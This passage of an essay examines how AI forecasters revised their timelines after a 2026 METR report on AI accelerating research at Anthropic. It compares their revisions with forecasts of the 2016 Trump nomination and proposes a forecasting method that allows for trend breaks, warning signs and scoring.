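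By July Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year. He cited useful agents arriving sooner than he expected, AI companies' revenue, Anthropic's reports of faster research, the jump in ability with Mythos, and evidence that long reasoning costs less than he had feared. But the next Anthropic model seemed to return to the old rate of progress, so he thought Mythos was probably a single jump caused by a larger training run. He said he would treat another acceleration as important evidence, and METR reported one four months later.

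The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, links experts' new forecasts to evidence that AI is speeding up research.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Change | Path | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI that replaces programmers | 2028 to late 2029, then mid-2028 | Reversed | Slower progress in 2025, then a faster METR trend |
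| Lifland | AI that replaces programmers | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Reversed | Faster METR trend, useful coding agents |
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029, then all: likely in 2027 | Sudden | METR's report on Anthropic |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman programmers | 2032 to 2031 | One small step | Events that resembled the scenario |
| LEAP experts | AI's impact by 2040 | 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10 | Small net change | – |
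| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by 2028 | 15% to just under 30% | Large step | Success on big programming tasks |
| Wiblin | Artificial general intelligence | About a year sooner | Reversed | Agents, revenue, faster research |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 to about 2028 | Only two dates reported | AI speeding up research |

The milestones differ, so dates in different rows can't be compared directly. Kokotajlo's first date, for example, was for the start of runaway progress, not the automation of programming.

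The forecasters who tied their dates to a measured trend revised most, and in both directions. A forecaster who extends a noisy trend should move the date later when growth slows and earlier when it speeds up, so a change of direction is not in itself a mistake. It would be a mistake to move the date by a year and a half each time the measurement changed slightly. This can happen because dates for an exponential process are sensitive to small changes. In the calculation above, cutting the doubling time by six weeks moved the date by 18 months.

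### Why some forecasters don't expect 2027

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people revised their forecasts too quickly.

His first argument is that METR's report, which found that AI is speeding up AI research, is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. People who expect a long wait mostly think the obstacle lies elsewhere, for example in collecting data from fields where a computer can't easily check the answer. If they are right, AI research could still speed up now, so METR's finding is about equally probable whether the wait is long or short, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. By this argument, people who barely revised their dates for superintelligence after the report may have responded correctly, but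 they should still have revised their dates for the automation of AI research.

Wiblin describes this obstacle as a gap between clean and messy tasks. AI systems that ran a real shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm kept them open but lost money. He adds that nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or how far training on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

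Second, Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not experiment compute, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute when they become more productive. He calculates that twice the expected amount of experiment compute would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. The square-root formula in the previous section gives a similar answer if better algorithms account for a little over half of all progress.

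He also doubts the staff's estimates of their own speed-up, which reached 12 times in October. He calculates that even if the speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic would be better off losing 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. But these figures leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, because the question compared current models with GPT-5.2 and not with having no AI.

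Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which explains only part of what METR found. METR's central estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), though different assumptions about how hard the test problems are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Tadepalli expects the true contribution of AI labor to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI survey implies, which would narrow the gap. His argument shows that AI's share of the speed-up may be much smaller than 80 percent, but not that the speed-up is an illusion.

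His evidence from Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. DeepMind's Gemini models had caught up with rivals' public models, although its results on automating research looked less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. If AI labor were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still lag on models it hasn't released.

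He also calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric," meaning that people respond much more to evidence of fast progress than to evidence against it. This can't be true of everyone, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wiblin all lengthened their timelines in 2025. The description may fit November 2026 better, when reports of acceleration were vivid and alarming.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and he worries that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline. But he thinks that in many of the November revisions, people were "fixing their failure to update previously." Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster research for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

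By the averaging rule, anyone who had thought METR would probably confirm the companies' accounts should already have moved most of the way toward believing them before the report appeared. Only people who had seriously doubted those accounts were justified in making a large revision. Their doubt was reasonable, since the companies benefit from seeming to progress quickly, and no outsider had been able to examine internal data and interview staff before METR spent 11 weeks doing so.

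Some forecasts for 2027 are precise enough to score. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the 2026 breakthroughs, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance of coming true. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wished it had been more exact and had included intermediate steps that others could check along the way.

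The sceptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts, among other things, that at the end of that year AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and will not have fully automated AI research. People will argue about the first prediction, since METR's finding might already count as self-improvement. The second conflicts almost directly with the AI Futures Project's forecast, and by January 2028 it should be fairly clear which was right.

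## What can the nomination race teach about forecasting AI, and where does the comparison fail?

People who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and people who doubt it can both draw partly correct comparisons with the Trump race. The first group can compare the doubters with pundits who kept waiting for Trump's polls to fall. The doubters can reply that the curves behind the 2027 forecasts, like *The Party Decides*, extrapolate from a short record.

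### What the two cases share

Sixteen contested nominations were weak evidence for a law of politics, and forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no completed cases at all. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can score AGI forecasts until AGI arrives. They add that most influential forecasting models come from a single team or person, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

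Forecasters in both fields have also reported a theory's prediction as their forecast, without allowing for the chance that the theory was wrong. The model that Lifland and colleagues used in August 2026 gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that METR's findings implied three months later. But that was the chance if the model was right, just as Noel's "literally no chance" was Trump's chance if Noel's theory was right. Suppose the group had allowed a 20 percent chance that its model was badly wrong, and a 30 percent chance of such a speed-up if it was. With these invented numbers, its forecast would have been 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 9 percent.

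A third similarity is that forecasters treated new measurements as temporary. FiveThirtyEight expected Trump's support to vanish as Cain's and Bachmann's had. Todd similarly discounted the faster AI progress since 2024 by setting his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He predicted a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53 percent a year earlier. He discounted the new evidence less than the pundits did and put numbers on his discount, which made the mistake easier to find and correct.

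Reputations were at stake in both cases too. Noel was defending his own book, and a commenter on Sam Wang's site observed that the livelihoods of Silver's staff depended partly on his reputation as a forecaster. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One interviewee said that anyone who raises the subject among academics risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Skeptics replied that companies need to impress investors.

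The sample was small and not random, and company researchers may know more because they see results that outsiders don't. But in 2015 most American analysts felt pressure toward the same answer, whereas AI researchers feel pressure in opposite directions depending on where they work. An outsider can therefore learn something by asking who holds a view that is unpopular with their colleagues.

### Where the comparison fails

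In 2015 the theory and the polls disagreed, and Wang trusted the polls. AI forecasters cannot simply trust the measurements over the theory, because most of the theories they trust are curves drawn through past measurements. Someone who extends a benchmark trend therefore resembles Wang when a skeptic dismisses the data, but resembles Silver when new data rise above the trend. Pollsters also ask Republicans nearly the same question they will answer in the voting booth, while a benchmark score is a less direct indicator of whether AI can do a researcher's job.

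The nomination also had a fixed date and an undisputed winner. Questions about AI are harder to settle. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labor, which sounds like a similar question, was 2116. AI's abilities are also uneven, so a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20 percent.

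AI forecasters do have far more data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the score rises. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. The formula puts models that never took the same test on one scale, so researchers can keep measuring progress after a benchmark saturates.

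The leading models gained 0.35 units a year on this scale before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward. Sixteen nominations are too few to date a change of pace that precisely. But many of the 1,324 scores provide overlapping evidence, like polls taken in the same week, because a single number for each model accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the variation on the best-covered benchmarks.

Any news organization could poll Republicans without Trump's permission, but AI companies control much of the evidence about their models. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a popular leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's score. METR agreed to let Anthropic redact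 non-public information from its report, and METR's findings depended on some of what was removed, though it kept the right to say so.

When updating, a forecaster should allow for companies choosing which results to release. If a company would have kept quiet about a poor result, a published good result is weaker evidence than it looks. A few months without announcements are also weak evidence of a slowdown, because a company may be holding back its best model.

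Forecasts can affect AI more than they affect nominations. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, became a target that chip makers planned around, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." AI forecasts can also attract money and talent, or alarm people enough to slow development. Lifland and colleagues gave dates and called for a pause in the same post. Their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the forecast would be hard to score if a government heeded the warning. Something similar may have happened in 2020, when Democrats who remembered 2016 rallied to Biden, but a pundit's odds on Trump probably changed few votes.

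An AI trend can also break in either direction. Progress may speed up because AI is doing more of the research, or slow down because companies cannot keep increasing the compute they train with. A forecaster who has only lost confidence in the trend does not yet know whether to move the forecast date earlier or later, whereas a failure of the theory of nominations in 2016 could only raise Trump's chances.

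### Which errors to expect

To apply the urn experiments on system neglect to AI, a forecaster has to estimate how often the rules change between one informative signal and the next. Suppose a trend has a 2 percent chance of breaking each month and important results arrive once a quarter. The chance of a break between signals is then about 6 percent. After a signal that is nine times as probable if the trend has broken, the correct probability of a break is 36 percent, but someone with the average distortions in the replication would say about 17 percent. After a weak signal, only 1.5 times as probable if the trend has broken, the correct probability is 9 percent and the same person would say 10.

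So the experiments suggest that AI forecasters will react much too little to clear evidence of a change, and about right or slightly too much to ambiguous evidence. But the people in the experiments were guessing about urns, not forecasting AI, and the 2 percent is invented. Todd's halfway forecasts fit this pattern, as does the LEAP panel's expectation that time horizons would grow more slowly than METR had measured, but Todd and the panel may have had other good reasons for caution.

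### A forecast that allows for a break

Sam Wang wrote in January 2016 that models like *The Party Decides* are "only as good as the likelihood that the trends will continue." A forecaster can write that likelihood down and use it, in five steps.

1. Name the theory behind the forecast.
2. State the chance that it will fail before the forecast resolves.
3. List in advance the observations that would show it had failed.
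4. Make a separate forecast for each case and average them.
5. Score the result.

Suppose a forecaster's theory is that the leading models will keep improving at their present rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, and the forecaster wants to predict whether they will reach some high score within a year. If the trend has a 2 percent chance of breaking each month, the chance that it lasts twelve months is 0.98^12, or 78.5 percent, which leaves a 21.5 percent chance of a break within the year.

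Suppose further that the models have a 10 percent chance of reaching the score if the trend holds, 70 percent if it breaks upward and 1 percent if it breaks downward. The 70 percent has to cover breaks that come early in the year and those that come too late to help much. If both kinds of break are equally likely, the forecast is

0.785 × 0.10 + 0.1075 × 0.70 + 0.1075 × 0.01 = 0.155.

About half of the 15.5 percent comes from the upward break, which has only an 11 percent chance of happening.

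For the third step, suppose his warning sign is a gain over the first six months at least one and a half times as large as the trend implies. If there is an upward break during the year, he gives the sign only a 45 percent chance, since many breaks would come too late to show in the first six months. He gives it 10 percent if the trend holds, because measurements are noisy, and 5 percent if there is a downward break. He can then use Bayes' rule to calculate what he will believe if the sign appears and if it doesn't.

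| After six months | Upward break | No break | Downward break | Forecast for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 10.8% | 78.5% | 10.8% | 15.5% |
| Sign appears | 37% | 59% | 4% | 32% |
| Sign does not appear | 7% | 81% | 12% | 13% |

The sign has about a 13 percent chance of appearing. The two later forecasts, 32 percent if it appears and 13 percent if it doesn't, average 15.5 percent when weighted by their chances, following the consistency rule from the Iowa calculation. He can publish both forecasts in January so that he cannot dismiss a surprising result in July as a bubble. A commentator in the summer of 2015 could likewise have published how a Trump lead in December would change the forecast.

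Ho and colleagues counted a change of pace as an acceleration only if the new rate was at least twice the old. The new rate they found in April 2024 was 1.95 times the old, so it just missed the threshold. Yet a forecaster who extended the trend from September 2024 would have somewhat underestimated progress over the following year. Setting the threshold below the smallest change that would matter is safer, though it produces more false alarms.

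Scoring the final result does little to separate forecasters who disagree slightly. If 15.5 percent is the right probability, a forecaster who says 10 percent will have a Brier score about 0.003 worse per question on average, but luck makes the gap on any single question many times larger. Separating the two reliably would take roughly 700 independent questions. Scoring is more useful for large disagreements and for intermediate steps, such as how often trends break and how often the warning signs are right. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* ten months after it came out because they had put many measurable predictions into it. The AI Futures Project also plans to revise its dates roughly every quarter, which should make it less likely to revise only after dramatic news.

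### Warning signs people have proposed

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose watching for early signs of transformative progress, and *Canaries in Technology Mines* sets out a method. Researchers ask experts for milestones, then work with them to map which milestones depend on which. Milestones that several others depend on are called "canaries," after the birds miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The method suits step three well because it makes experts state beforehand why a milestone matters.

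*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarizes an interview in which Cotra suggests that AI companies publish their best internal scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, instead of when they release a model. Companies could then no longer choose when to report, though they could still choose which tests to use. She also wants to know what share of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. The usual figure, how much code AI writes, doesn't show whether people still have to check every line. And she wants more randomized trials of how much AI speeds up real work, because the results so far conflict.

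Companies may not want to share such figures. A third party could publish an industry average, but Cotra doubts that this would protect anyone, since there are so few companies that people could guess the individual figures. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, but she thinks a small agency would struggle to interpret them quickly or to warn others convincingly on its own, so she prefers publication. METR's redacted report is an example of the compromise she wants to avoid, because outsiders learn its conclusion but cannot weigh most of the evidence.

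Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if, for example, an AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Their list of indicators shows how quickly such signs can arrive. In April 2026 they described leading models as well below experts on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, although one model had already scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in February. By November models had nearly saturated both tests. One of the researchers interviewed in 2025 guessed that models might need five more doublings to reach a time horizon of 40 hours. The best models were finishing tasks of about that length by November 2026.

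Some jumps may come without warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly did much better once users prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster watching the effect of larger training runs would have missed this improvement because it came from prompting. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

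### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the break rate is a guess, and published evidence supports very different figures. AI Impacts found only about 0.001 large, clear discontinuities per trend per year. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the question open but finds no convincing reason to expect a higher rate for AI. But AI Impacts counted only single jumps worth at least a century of progress, so a doubling of the pace would not qualify.

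Counting changes of pace gives a much higher rate. Ho and colleagues date one to April 2024, and METR's findings imply another at Anthropic since October 2025. Two changes in the 44 months between GPT-4's release and METR's report is a rate of about 4.5 percent a month. That is probably too high for an ordinary AI trend, because researchers looked for changes where they already suspected them, and the second concerns only one company.

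| Monthly chance of a break | Chance within a year | Forecast if up and down are equally likely | Forecast if all breaks are upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% (AI Impacts' rate) | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 21.5% | 15.5% | 23% |
| 4.5% | 43% | 21% | 36% |

Within the range of rates that recent AI history supports, the direction of a break in the trend affects the forecast about as much as the guessed rate of breaks does. Both recent breaks were upward, which is a reason to give an upward break somewhat more than half of the chance, though two cases are too few to support much more. A forecaster who only extends the trend is also making a guess, because that assumes a rate of zero.

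Another objection is that a list of warning signs will produce too many alarms. In simulations, the method of Ho and colleagues usually noticed a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised false alarms in 38 percent of runs with no acceleration. With a 2 percent monthly break rate, the chance of an upward break in a given quarter is about 3 percent. Even if the method never missed a break, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 7 percent. Three independent alarms would raise it to 36 percent, but AI measurements are seldom independent, because they use many of the same models and tests.

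An alarm of this kind should therefore lead a forecaster to check other evidence and adjust the odds a little, so that a false alarm does little harm. Ho and colleagues recommend using it this way. False alarms do far more harm when they trigger a policy. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" for other reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, with no dramatic change in policy.

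Precise signs also have a drawback. As one of the 25 researchers put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with self-improving AI, which is what people worry about but is hard to check. Forecasters can use several concrete signs and give each a modest likelihood ratio, so that no single sign has to represent the whole danger. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) did something similar in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding estimates based on programmers' speed and company revenue to their estimate from time horizons.

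*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) offers a looser test, treating AI as ordinary technological progress as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. The test is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large an error would count as failure, so two people could disagree about whether the underestimate of late 2024 was one.

The last objection is that one case proves little. People study Trump's nomination because it was surprising, and a writer who chose the 2012 race would conclude that forecasters should trust the theory and ignore sudden leaders. Silver made roughly that mistake when he learned too much from Cain's collapse. The procedure also doesn't correct a wrong break rate. A forecaster who says 15.5 percent when the right number is 10 loses as much, on average, as one who says 10 when the right number is 15.5. The Trump race can show how a small doubt about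 a theory comes to dominate a forecast, but to know how much to doubt an AI trend, forecasters have to count how often such trends have broken.
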